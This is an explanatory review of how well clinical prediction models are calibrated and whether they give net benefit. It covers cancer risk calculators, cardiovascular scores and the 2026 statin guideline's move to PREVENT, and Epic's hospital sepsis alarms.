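The two faults are unlikely to matter equally in a clinic, although they look symmetrical on a decision curve. Van Calster and Vickers suggest a threshold of around 10% for further cancer tests, because a delayed diagnosis is much worse than an unneeded test. The men in the earlier examples had thresholds of 5% and 20%. Few men would require a risk above 41% before agreeing to a biopsy, so Sunnybrook's underestimates are more worrying. At thresholds of 5% to 20%, the other calculator's overestimates mostly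 push men towards a biopsy they would have had anyway under the default policy.

Both harms are calculated from men with known biopsy results. The validation did not follow men who had skipped a biopsy because of a calculator's result, so it cannot show how many missed cancers would have caused illness.

### Ovarian tumours

When an ultrasound shows a mass on an ovary, the doctor has to judge whether it is cancer and choose between surgery and watching the mass. One threshold for recommending surgery is an estimated cancer risk of 10%. Van Calster and Vickers note that mistaking an invasive tumour for a benign one delays the operation and reduces the chance of a cure, which is considerably worse than an unnecessary operation. The threshold is low for that reason, so errors in low predicted risks can change the decision.

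The event rates in the 17-centre study of ovarian tumours, 26% at cancer centres and 10% at other hospitals, give an idea of how large such errors could be. Suppose a model is well calibrated at the cancer centres and a doctor at another hospital uses it unchanged. If only the event rate differed, a displayed risk of 10% would correspond to a real risk of 3.4%, and a displayed 26% to a real 10%. Every woman with a displayed risk between 10% and 26% would then be advised to have surgery although her real risk was below the 10% threshold. This calculation is rough because the two settings also differed in other ways.

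Van Calster and colleagues use the Risk of Ovarian Malignancy Algorithm (ROMA) to show how to check a model's calibration and update it. They test it on women whom doctors had already selected for surgery. Surgery allows a reliable diagnosis because a pathologist can examine the tumour, but a surgical sample leaves out every woman whose doctor decided to watch and wait. Chest-pain tables built on catheter patients have the same limitation. Calibration among women having surgery is little guide to the risk of a woman with a small, simple-looking cyst, who is most likely to benefit from being told that she can go home.

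### Models that read images

Newer diagnostic models take the scan itself as input, and researchers often publish them without any evidence of calibration. In *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores*, Bašković and Pogorelić (2026) found this problem in research on childhood appendicitis, where the decision is whether to operate. In a recent ten-year series, about one in eight appendix operations removed a healthy appendix. They appraised ten studies in detail and surveyed a wider literature that includes neural networks trained on ultrasound images. The reports focused on discrimination, and calibration and external validation were inconsistent and often absent.

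One random forest using routine clinical and blood measurements reached an AUROC of 0.996 in an external group of patients. Bašković and Pogorelić rightly see such a high figure as more a warning sign than a success. Almost any test looks accurate in a group full of advanced cases, but surgeons need help with children whose symptoms are unclear.

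## Cardiovascular risk scores and statin treatment

By early 2015, researchers had published at least 1,382 models that predict heart disease, stroke or their complications. *Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work* describes a registry of these models kept by a research group at Tufts in the United States. When the group searched the literature in 2017, it found no external validation for 807 of them, or 58%. For the rest, the AUROC was the only measure that researchers routinely reported, so a doctor could find out how well a model ranked patients, but usually not whether its predicted risks were right.

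### 158 tests in clinical trial data

In *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models* (2022), Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues in the Tufts group ran their own tests of 104 of the models on patients from clinical trials, in 158 pairings of a model with a trial. Some models predicted a first heart attack or stroke in people without heart disease. Others predicted outcomes in patients who already had an acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or a threatened one) or heart failure. Clinicians judged how closely each trial's patients resembled the people used to build the model, and classed 57 pairings as related and 101 as distantly related.

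The models' median AUROC was 0.76 in the original data and 0.64 in the trials. About half of this fall came from case mix, because trials admit patients within a fairly narrow range of risk, and similar patients are harder to rank. The researchers estimated the effect of case mix by calculating the AUROC that each model would have had among the trial patients if all its predicted risks had been correct. They attributed any further drop to the model itself.

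Calibration was poor as well. The median calibration slope was 0.77 in related trials and 0.59 in distantly related ones, so the predicted risks were usually too extreme. The typical gap between predicted risk and observed frequency was half the event rate, or 5 percentage points if 10% of patients have the event.

A slope of 0.59 is enough to change which patients get treated. Suppose the model is right for patients with a predicted risk of 10%. A predicted risk of 20% then corresponds to a real risk of about 15%, and a predicted risk of 5% to about 7%. A doctor who treats patients at a predicted risk of 20% or more will therefore treat some whose real risk is about 15%, while a doctor with a threshold of 5% will fail to treat some patients whose real risk is above 5%.

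Gulati and colleagues calculated net benefit at every threshold from half to twice the event rate. At some threshold in this range, 91% of the models had a lower net benefit than treating everyone or treating no one. The full report also compares the models with the better of these two defaults at just three thresholds: half the event rate, the event rate and twice the event rate. Only 22 of 132 evaluations (17%) did at least as well as that default at all three.

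The researchers then updated the models with the trial data. Correcting the intercept, which moves all predictions up or down together, removed the harm for every model when the decision threshold equaled the event rate. At thresholds of half and twice the event rate, a substantial risk of harm remained until they also corrected the slope.

The formula for net benefit explains this difference. When the threshold equals the event rate, the formula reduces to

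net benefit = event rate × (share of patients with the event who are flagged − share of patients without it who are flagged).

When the treatment threshold equals the event rate in the new population, using a model is better than treating everyone or treating no one if it flags a larger share of the patients who go on to have the event than of those who do not. Even a model with an AUROC of 0.64 should do this easily, unless its predictions are so far off that nearly all patients fall on the same side of the threshold and the result depends on chance. Correcting the intercept shifts the predictions so that the threshold is in the middle of them again. At higher and lower thresholds, the predicted risks also need to be accurate for patients far from the average, which depends on the calibration slope.

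These results show how risky it is to use an untested model, but they do not measure how many patients come to harm. The harm is calculated, because nobody treated the trial patients according to the models. The group used the trials whose data it could obtain, and no trial closely matched the data used to develop a model. The trials' narrow case mix also reduced the benefit that could offset the models' errors. The 91% includes models that were harmful in only a small part of the threshold range, perhaps at thresholds no doctor would use. The 17% is less open to this objection, although those three thresholds were also arbitrary.

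### One parameter in Norway

A model that gives the wrong risks may need only a small correction. In *Development of risk models of incident hypertension using machine learning*, Schjerven, Ingeström and colleagues (2024) studied 17,852 people in the Norwegian HUNT health survey whose blood pressure was below the hypertension threshold in the mid-1990s. Eleven years later, 24% had high blood pressure. The researchers built several machine-learning models to predict this and compared them with an American model from the Framingham study. That model also predicts new high blood pressure, and is different from the heart risk score that British doctors once used.

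Among 5,356 people held out for testing, the Framingham model had an AUROC of 0.786, compared with 0.795 for the best new models. Its predicted risks were too high, and differed from the observed frequencies by 11.5 percentage points on average. Its net benefit was lower than the new models' and negative at high thresholds. After the researchers re-estimated one parameter of the model with Norwegian data, the average error fell to 1.0 percentage point, the AUROC stayed the same, and the decision curve came close to those of the best new models.

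Earlier teams had refitted the Framingham model to Korean and Iranian populations. These versions ranked the Norwegians as well as the original did, but their average errors were 20 to 25 points, about twice the original's.

The Framingham model's overestimates would probably have done little harm in practice. Doctors have no agreed threshold for acting on a predicted risk of high blood pressure, but the studies that Schjerven and colleagues list used thresholds from 4% to 20%. These are all below the Norwegian event rate of 24%, and overestimation matters little in that range.

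### The Pooled Cohort Equations

Statins reduce the risk of heart attack and stroke by a similar proportion in most people, so people at higher risk benefit more. In 2013, American guidelines began using the Pooled Cohort Equations to decide who should be offered a statin. The equations use age, sex, race, cholesterol, blood pressure, smoking and diabetes to estimate a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack, a stroke or death from coronary disease. Doctors could discuss a statin with patients whose risk was at least 5%, and were advised to recommend one at 7.5% or more.

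The Pooled Cohort Equations came from about 25,000 people in older studies, including some born before 1930. In *Performance of the Framingham risk models and pooled cohort equations*, Damen, Pajouheshnia and colleagues (2019) pooled 112 external validations of these equations and two Framingham heart models. The pooled ratios of observed to expected events, calculated separately for men and women, ranged from 0.58 to 0.79, so the average predicted risk was about 1.3 to 1.7 times the observed risk. The error varied widely between populations. Overestimation was larger in Europe than in the United States, and the Pooled Cohort Equations underestimated risk in a Chinese and a Korean population.

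Most of the pooled calibration slopes were close to 1, so the main error was in the overall level of predicted risk. Refitting the whole model therefore added little to the improvement from simple updates. The exception was the equation for women in the Pooled Cohort Equations, which had a slope of about 0.8.

Damen and colleagues also compared average predicted and observed risks with the 7.5% threshold. For 17% of people, their group's average predicted risk was above 7.5% but its observed risk was below. The opposite was true for only 1%. This comparison assumes that treatment during follow-up did not lower the observed risks, an assumption central to the later dispute over the new equations.

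The overestimates led some doctors to argue against using risk scores at all and to propose giving statins to anyone who would have qualified for a successful statin trial. The American professional bodies kept risk-based treatment but replaced the equations.

### Why the threshold had to change as well

In March 2026 the American College of Cardiology, the American Heart Association and nine other organisations published the *Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (Blumenthal, Morris and colleagues, 2026), which adopted a set of equations called PREVENT. The developers used data from about 3.3 million American adults to build the equations and tested them on another 3.3 million. The equations cover ages 30 to 79, leave out race, and add kidney function and current statin use. They rank people about as well as the old equations did and are much better calibrated.

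PREVENT's estimates are generally 40% to 50% lower than the old ones for the same person, so the old estimates are about 1.7 to 2 times as high.

The guideline's threshold comes from comparing benefit with harm. In the trials, a moderate-intensity statin reduced cardiovascular events by about 35%. At a ten-year risk of 3%, that prevents about one event for every 95 people treated. The guideline panel estimated that ten years of treatment also causes about one new case of diabetes for every 95 people, so the two are equal at a risk of 3%. The earlier formula for prognostic models, which divides the harm of treatment by the relative risk reduction, gives the same result (1.05% / 0.35 = 3%). High-intensity statins prevent more events but cause more diabetes, and for them the two are equal at a risk of about 7%.

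This calculation counts a new case of diabetes as equal to a heart attack or stroke, although the panel acknowledges that they are not equally severe. A patient who considers diabetes half as bad would have a threshold of 1.5%. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the cost and inconvenience of a daily pill.

The break-even point for statin treatment was already a 3% event rate in 2013, but the panel set the threshold for considering a statin at a predicted risk of 5% because it suspected that the Pooled Cohort Equations overestimated risk. A predicted 5% corresponded to a real risk of about 3%. Once PREVENT had corrected the predictions, the threshold had to drop to 3%, or doctors would have withheld statins from people who stood to benefit.

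Suppose 1,000 people have a risk of 7.5% on the old equations and a real risk of 4%. A moderate-intensity statin would prevent about 14 events among them over ten years and cause 10 or 11 cases of diabetes. Under the old guideline, their doctors would have recommended the drug. With PREVENT and the same 7.5% threshold, these people would have been far below the threshold. According to two projections from 2024, one in *JAMA*, this combination would have removed the recommendation for 14 to 17 million adults.

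The new guideline matches the old and new categories as follows.

| Ten-year risk | Old equations | PREVENT | Advice on statins in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | below 5% | below 3% | reasonable only with high cholesterol or high 30-year risk |
| Borderline | 5% to below 7.5% | 3% to below 5% | reasonable after discussion |
| Intermediate | 7.5% to below 20% | 5% to below 10% | recommended |
| High | 20% or more | 10% or more | recommended at high intensity |

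The new 3% threshold therefore corresponds to the old 5%, and the new 5% to the old 7.5%. However, epocrates' *New ACC/AHA dyslipidemia guideline shifts prevention earlier, endorses PREVENT risk model* (2026) equates the new 3% with the old 7.5%. A doctor who relied on it might think that a statin is now recommended from 3%, when that is only the point at which to start considering one.

The old and new categories match only roughly. Reducing 7.5% by 40% to 50% gives 3.75% to 4.5%, which is below the new 5% threshold, so some people just inside the old intermediate group are now borderline. For them, the advice weakens from recommending a statin to discussing one, even though their real risk has not changed.

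Net benefit is small near the threshold, so under the guideline, doctors who are still unsure about a patient with borderline or intermediate risk can order a coronary calcium scan. If the scan shows no calcium, it is reasonable to put off treatment and repeat the scan in three to seven years, unless the patient smokes, has diabetes or has another high-risk condition.

### Who is now offered a statin

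The guideline changed the equations, the thresholds and the time over which doctors consider risk together. Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect of each change separately in *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*. They used a national survey of 24,199 people aged 30 to 79, representing about 180 million adults, and counted everyone who takes a statin or qualifies for one.

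American guidelines grade their advice on statins. Class 1 treatment "is recommended", while class 2 treatment is "reasonable" or may be considered. The number of people eligible for statins depends heavily on whether class 2 is included.

| Comparison with the 2018 guideline | Change in adults taking or qualifying for a statin |
|---|---|
| PREVENT with the old 7.5% threshold | −10.4 million |
| Lowering that threshold to 5% | +7.4 million |
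| Net change, class 1 | −3.0 million |
| Net change, class 1 and class 2 together | +20.8 million |

The last two rows have different starting points, so they should not be added. Class 1 falls from 77.5 to 74.5 million people, while the wider total rises from 86.2 to 107.0 million.

Class 1 shrinks by more among people aged 40 to 75, by 5.3 million. The old equations did not apply to people over 75, and PREVENT adds 2.1 million people aged 76 to 79. Trials suggest that statins prevent fewer events after 75, so an accurate predicted risk may be least useful for estimating the benefit of treatment in this older group.

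Diao and colleagues attribute most of the increase of 20.8 million to a new rule for people aged 30 to 59. A statin is now reasonable for them if their ten-year risk is below 3% but their 30-year risk is at least 10%. Lower ten-year thresholds cannot explain the increase. The guideline panel had found that, on ten-year risk alone, 26 million untreated adults aged 40 to 75 would reach the threshold for considering a statin under the old equations with a 5% threshold, compared with 25 million under PREVENT with a 3% threshold.

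Two other analyses of the same national survey found increases of similar size. One, published in *JAMA* in July 2026, found that 21.5 million more people qualified, bringing the total to 88 million, or nearly two-thirds of adults aged 30 to 79 without known cardiovascular disease. The American College of Cardiology's *NHANES Analyses Shed Light on Expanded Statin Eligibility, Treatment Gaps* attributes this to the lower thresholds, but the panel's comparison makes that unlikely to be the main cause. The other, published in the cardiology journal *JACC* in August, considered only adults not yet taking cholesterol-lowering drugs. The share who qualified rose from 26% to 41%, an increase of nearly 25 million people. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline*, 16 million people aged 30 to 59 had a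 high 30-year risk but a low ten-year risk, twice as many as had a ten-year risk of at least 3%.

Results for individuals can also change while the totals stay stable. Another of the *JAMA* analyses found that 22% of adults aged 40 to 79 change risk category under the new guideline, 14% to a lower one and 7% to a higher one. Men, Black adults and smokers were most likely to move down, while women and people with diabetes were most likely to move up. PREVENT rescales the old risks, and its new inputs and weights also change how people rank by risk.

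Black adults lose the most class 1 recommendations. Among them, the share taking or qualifying for a statin falls by 4.3 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points overall. Diao and colleagues think this is probably because the old equations gave Black adults a higher baseline risk, while PREVENT does not use race. They worry that the change will widen the treatment gap, because Black adults already have higher cardiovascular mortality and receive fewer of the statins that guidelines recommend.

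Whether this is a loss depends on calibration among Black adults near the 5% threshold. If the old equations overestimated their risk, the people who lose the recommendation had less to gain from a statin than their doctors thought. But a model without race can be calibrated for the whole population and still underestimate risk in one group, as in the earlier smoking example. Blumenthal and colleagues report that PREVENT is more accurate than the old equations in every demographic group. That is a good reason to prefer it, but it could still misestimate risk in some groups.

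All these figures count people who qualify for a statin under the guideline. How many will take one depends on them and their doctors, particularly in class 2, where the guideline recommends a discussion first.

### Risk over thirty years

The 30-year rule makes treatment depend on a number that is much harder to check. Risk rises with age, so a 45-year-old with a 30-year risk of 10% will face most of it after 55. If the risk were constant, it would be about 3.4% per decade, close to the ten-year threshold.

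The guideline's argument for starting early is that arteries respond to decades of exposure to cholesterol, so a statin taken at 45 may prevent a heart attack at 70. Long-term observational studies support this. No trial has tested it directly in people whose youth keeps their ten-year risk below 3%, because such a trial would take too long. Whether to start early or wait until the ten-year risk reaches 3% depends on how much protection people lose by waiting, which calibration cannot determine.

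Calibration still matters for the cut-off. If statins cause diabetes at the same rate throughout, 30 years of treatment would cause about 3.2 cases per 100 people. With a 35% reduction in events, the break-even risk is about 9%. Someone with a predicted risk of 10% but a real risk of 7.5% would appear to be above the break-even risk when they are below it. This calculation is probably too pessimistic for younger people, because statins cause diabetes almost only in those who already have raised blood sugar, but it shows that the margin is small.

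Nobody has yet shown that the 30-year predictions are accurate for the people who will now receive them. Diao and colleagues used a survey without validated 30-year outcomes, and they call for external validation. Any such study must use people whose blood pressure and cholesterol were measured 30 years ago. Doctors then prescribed fewer statins and treated heart disease differently, so a model calibrated for those people may not be calibrated for people who are 45 today.

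Nearly 80% of people aged 50 to 59 now meet at least one class 1 or class 2 criterion for statin treatment, compared with 60% under the 2018 guideline. Among those aged 40 to 49, the share rises from 27% to 42%. For people in their fifties, the guideline is getting close to offering everyone a statin, so predicted risk makes less difference to the decision.

### Predictions learned from people on statins

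The most serious criticism of PREVENT is that many of the people in its data took statins. A patient deciding whether to start a statin needs to know the risk without one. If the equations were fitted to data in which statins prevented some heart attacks, the predictions will be too low for this decision, however accurate they are for a treated population. The hypothetical sepsis warning raised the same problem.

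Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues (2025), in *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure*, studied 193,885 members of a health plan in Southern California. When follow-up began in 2013, none had cardiovascular disease or diabetes, or had recently taken a statin. Over the next ten years, 51% received no statin. Patient Care Online's *Pooled Cohort Equations vs PREVENT* gives the results for people with a predicted risk from 7.5% to just under 10%.

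| Equations | Average predicted risk | Observed, everyone | Observed, never on a statin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Cohort Equations | 8.7% | 4.5% | 8.3% |
| PREVENT | 8.6% | 8.1% | 13.5% |

The two rows describe different people, because someone with a PREVENT risk of 8.6% would have had a much higher risk on the old equations. PREVENT's estimates were accurate for the whole group but far too low for people who never took a statin, for whom the old equations were nearly right. Taken at face value, this means the guideline replaced a good estimate of untreated risk with a poor one.

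However, the gap is too large for statins alone to explain. Suppose everyone in the PREVENT row had an untreated risk of 13.5%. If they had all taken a moderate-intensity statin from the first day, a 35% reduction would have lowered their risk to 8.8%. The observed risk for the whole group was lower, at 8.1%, even though some members took no statin. The same calculation for the old equations gives 5.4%, against an observed 4.5%. The people who never took a statin must therefore have differed from the rest in other ways.

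Patients and doctors, not chance, decided who took a statin, a limitation Lee and colleagues acknowledge. People who accept a preventive drug may also take better care of their health. How patients were grouped may have added to the difference. Someone who had a fatal heart attack in the second year, before any prescription, counts as untreated, while a patient who started a statin in the fifth year must have survived the first four. This puts early deaths disproportionately in the untreated group and makes its risk look higher.

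Defenders of PREVENT can also point out that current statin use is one of its inputs. The predicted risk for a person who does not take a statin reflects the risk of people who were not taking one when follow-up started. This removes part of the problem, but some of those people began treatment later, which lowered their risk and therefore the prediction.

*Estimation of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk Among Patients in the Veterans Affairs* found that the Pooled Cohort Equations overestimated risk in American veterans and that adding statin use to the model did not improve discrimination. The researchers concluded that such models do not need to include statin use. This is a weaker defence of leaving it out, because the dispute is about whether the predicted risks are too low, and the AUROC does not measure that.

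Damen and colleagues provide better evidence against returning to the old equations. They cite research in which neither statin use nor missed events fully explained the overestimation. Their own review found as much overestimation in studies that excluded people already on treatment as in studies that included them, though few studies recorded who began treatment later. The old equations probably overestimated risk even in untreated people, whose risk PREVENT probably underestimates somewhat.

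A rough calculation suggests how far PREVENT's estimates fall below untreated risk. In the Californian group, 49% of people filled at least one statin prescription. If that share had taken a moderate-intensity statin for the full ten years, the average risk would have been 17% lower than without any statins. A PREVENT risk of 3% would then correspond to an untreated risk of about 3.6%, and the break-even point of 3% would correspond to a PREVENT risk of about 2.5%. The error would be smaller because many of these people started late or stopped early, but larger for people at high risk, who are more likely to take statins. An error of this size would deny a discussion of statins to some people slightly above the break-even point, for whom the choice makes little difference.

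When a doctor enters current values for someone who already takes a statin, PREVENT predicts their risk on treatment, which can fall below the threshold because the drug is working. Stopping the statin because of that low prediction would remove the treatment that lowered the risk. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility* instead estimated each patient's cholesterol before treatment and entered it with the statin input set to "no".

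## Hospital warning systems for sepsis and other acute illness

Unlike a heart risk score, which a doctor calculates once at an appointment, a hospital warning system recalculates a patient's risk many times a day and alerts staff when it is high. Most of these systems screen for sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs and is often fatal. Early antibiotics and fluids improve survival, but sepsis in its first hours is hard to tell from less serious illness.

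The best-studied models come from Epic Systems, a company with about 41% of the US market for hospital record software. Every 15 minutes, the software feeds a patient's latest vital signs, laboratory results, medication and other records into a model, which returns a score from 0 to 100. If the score reaches a cut-off that the hospital has chosen, an alert appears when a doctor or nurse opens the patient's chart. The clinician can then examine the patient, order tests or start treatment.

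If the score were a calibrated probability, the hospital could choose the cut-off as it would any other decision threshold. A hospital willing to make 19 fruitless bedside checks to find one case of sepsis would set it at 5%. The default policies are to check every patient or to have no alarm and rely on staff observation.

### The original Epic model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018 and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019, of which 7% involved sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.63. At a cut-off score of 6, the model raised an alarm in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have to check about eight patients to find one case.

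University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the federal ones and excluded scores recorded after the clinician intervened. A model whose AUROC comes partly from flagging patients whom doctors are already treating will look worse under the Michigan method.

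Sepsis occurred in 12% of the flagged hospitalisations and 5.4% of the others. By Hoessly's two conditions, the alarm was therefore better than both checking everyone and checking no one only if the hospital's risk threshold for checking a patient was between those two figures. At a threshold of 5%, checking everyone would have been better.

Even this range is generous, because it counts every sepsis case the alarm flagged, although doctors had already given most of those patients timely antibiotics. The alarm went off in 6,971 hospitalisations, and only 183 of those patients had sepsis that doctors had not treated in time. If the alarm could help only those 183 patients, staff would have made about 37 fruitless checks for each useful one.

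Alarms also came late in two county emergency departments in Houston. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 visits there. With the same cut-off of 6, sepsis followed within six hours in 7.6% of the visits with an alarm. Of the patients who had both sepsis and an alarm during their stay, half developed sepsis before the alarm.

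Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined three studies of the original Epic sepsis model at 11 sites. The pooled AUROC was 0.65, and individual sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The two lowest figures came from the two hospitals with the most sepsis, about 12% of admissions. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, also reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

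Patel and colleagues could not do the same for calibration, because most of the 22 studies they reviewed did not report it. But the PPVs they collected give indirect evidence. Epic's Deterioration Index, another score from 0 to 100, is used to flag patients on ordinary wards who may soon need intensive care or die. In a study of seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system, 14% of patients flagged at a cut-off of 54 deteriorated. Among Covid-19 patients at Michigan, 74% of those flagged at a cut-off of 69 did. The higher cut-off explains some of this difference, but the event rate probably explains more. It was 26% in the Covid-19 patients and a few per cent at Yale. A doctor who had learned at Yale what a score in the sixties means would have badly underestimated the risk for a Covid-19 patient at Michigan with the same score.

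### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022. It adds up the results of many small decision trees, and each health system can tune it on its own patients' records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 of the model on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four American health systems, all of which had tuned it first. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model on the same patients. To compare the sites, they found each one's cut-off for catching 60% of sepsis cases before onset.

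| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUROC | Cut-off that caught 60% | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Version 2 ranks patients much better than the original did, but at every site the PPV is lower than the cut-off read as a percentage. The gap is small enough to be rounding at Michigan, but it is 12 points at Emory and 15 at MetroHealth. If each patient had one score, and that score were a calibrated probability, a gap in this direction could arise only by chance. Everyone above a cut-off of 37, for example, would have a risk of at least 37%, so at least 37% of them should develop sepsis.

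Suppose Emory had set its alarm at 37 because it considered a 37% risk high enough to act on. Among 1,000 patients, 35 have sepsis, and the alarm flags 21 of them and 63 patients without sepsis. At a threshold of 37%, each false positive offsets 0.59 of a true positive, so the net benefit is 21 − 0.59 × 63, or about −16 true positives per 1,000 patients. The hospital would do better without an alarm. The same calculation gives a small loss at Michigan and larger losses at the other two sites.

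The alarm could still be useful to a hospital that ignored the percentage and used the PPV instead. At all four sites, at most 3% of unflagged patients and at least 13% of flagged patients developed sepsis. If an alarm leads to a bedside check by a nurse, and a 5% risk is enough to justify that check, then at every site the alarm is better than checking everyone or having no alarm. If an alarm leads to antibiotics without further examination, and doctors want a risk of at least 30% before starting them, the alarm does not meet that threshold at any site.

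This assumes that staff respond once per patient. The model produced a median of 93 scores per patient at Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth. When Wong and colleagues counted every score above the cut-off, only 3% to 5% were followed by sepsis within 12 hours. That is too few to justify even the nurse's check for each one, so hospitals usually silence further alarms for some hours after the first.

### Reading the score as a percentage

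The gap between the cut-off and the PPV shows how far off a hospital would be if it read the score as a probability, which is easy to do with a scale from 0 to 100. It does not show that the model fails to do what Epic promises, because Epic does not offer the score as a probability.

Repeated scoring could also produce such a gap without any miscalibration. The PPVs in the table count each patient once, at the first score above the cut-off. Suppose 100 patients reach a score of 40. Twenty of them have ten readings of 40 each, and half of these patients develop sepsis. The other 80 have a single reading of 40, and 12 of them develop sepsis. Sepsis follows 112 of the 280 readings, which is 40%, so the readings are perfectly calibrated. But only 22 of the 100 patients develop sepsis, so the PPV at the first alarm is 22%.

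That effect cannot explain the gaps at the four health systems. Wong and colleagues also checked whether sepsis followed each reading above the cut-off at any time during the stay. It followed 13% of these readings at Michigan, 26% in Oregon, 14% at Emory and 24% at MetroHealth. These figures are again below the cut-offs, so even after local tuning the readings were too high to serve as probabilities of sepsis later in the stay. A hospital deciding whether to answer a patient's first alarm needs the PPV at that alarm, whatever causes the gap.

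The range of cut-offs, from 14 to 37, is weaker evidence. A cut-off that catches 60% of cases is a score that 60% of patients with sepsis reach. If patients at one hospital arrive with obvious sepsis, a perfectly calibrated model gives them high risks, and the cut-off is high. Where sepsis develops slowly in patients already ill for other reasons, the risks and the cut-off are lower. The data fit this explanation, since sepsis began in the emergency department in 39% of cases at Michigan, 44% in Oregon, 60% at MetroHealth and 72% at Emory, and the cut-offs rise in the same order.

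However, if the scores were calibrated, the PPV would also rise with the cut-off, and it does not. In Oregon, 26% of patients who reached a score of 29 had sepsis, compared with 20% of those who reached 35 at MetroHealth. A score in the thirties therefore meant a higher risk in Oregon, and a doctor moving between the two hospitals would have to relearn the scale.

Version 2 gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% to 20% elsewhere. The cut-off that detected 60% of the remaining cases at Michigan therefore detected only about 42% of all cases there.

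Whether a patient counts as having sepsis also depends on what doctors do. The study used Sepsis-3, a research definition that requires signs of organ damage and a suspected infection, which the researchers identified by an order for a culture and antibiotics. An alarm that persuades a doctor to order both can help turn a false positive into a true one, which would inflate the PPV. Recorded sepsis did not become more common after version 2 went live, but this is only partly reassuring because the original model had already been sending alarms to the same doctors.

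Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested version 2 of Epic's sepsis model at a hospital group near Boston without local tuning. Clinicians did not see the scores, so the alarm could not influence the diagnosis. At the cut-off of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation, the positive predictive value was 14.5%. At a threshold probability of 25%, that is a net loss equivalent to about 20 true positives per 1,000 hospitalisations.

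Tuttle and colleagues also showed how much the AUROC depends on how it is calculated. With one score per patient, it was 0.86. When they calculated it at every hour of the stay, comparing patients' recent scores with whether sepsis began in the next eight hours, the average was 0.62. They argue that the usual method overstates the model's performance. For patients with sepsis, it uses only the highest score in the eight hours before onset, ignoring earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 4.7 hours, against 6.8 days for those with it, which gave the model less time to raise a false alarm. Silencing alarms for eight hours lowered the average further, to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm suppressed a correct one later.

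### One score and three definitions of sepsis

Calibration also depends on which official definition of sepsis a hospital uses. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested version 2 at Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital group. They trained it on about 250,000 local encounters from 2023, with Sepsis-3 as the outcome, then ran it silently on 198,494 encounters in 2024. They compared its scores with Sepsis-3, the SEP-1 rules that the US government uses to judge hospital quality, and the Adult Sepsis Event, a definition for public health surveillance.

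| Definition | Share of encounters | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.06 |

The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, but its calibration was also worst under SEP-1. With scores divided by 100, the average gap between score and observed frequency under SEP-1 was nearly six times the event rate.

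The differences in calibration seem to come from the event rates alone. The error and the event rate add up to about 8% under each definition, as expected if the average score were about 8 and too high throughout the range. The same scores would then overestimate risk by more when the definition counts fewer patients as septic. The scores are too high partly because Dutta and colleagues used the highest score from each encounter before the onset of sepsis, which is higher than a typical reading.

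The same score can't be a correct probability under all three definitions, because one of them counts more than twice as many cases as another. A hospital that wants calibrated risks must first decide which patients the alarm should identify.

Dutta and colleagues state that a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. No cut-off gave a PPV above 50%. The model did better at low scores. A cut-off of 9 flagged 21% of encounters and caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases, with a PPV of 11.4%. Because this PPV is above 9%, the alarm passes Hoessly's test for flagged patients at a threshold of 9%. Consistent with this, the decision curves showed a net benefit only at low thresholds.

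The best cut-off also depended on the group of patients. A cut-off of 9 best balanced sensitivity and specificity across all encounters, two-thirds of which ended with the patient going home from the emergency department. For patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the best balance was at a cut-off of 18, which 36% of them reached.

### When alarms multiply and the AUROC stays the same

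Once a hospital has chosen a cut-off, the number of alarms can still change from year to year. Rezk (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, studied this at a community hospital in Nürtingen, Germany, and a specialist heart and diabetes centre in Bad Oeynhausen, Germany. There were separate models for sepsis, acute kidney injury and delirium, which is sudden confusion common in older inpatients. The researchers applied the models, which were trained on earlier patients, to admissions from 2018 to 2021 in Nürtingen and from 2019 to 2021 in Bad Oeynhausen.

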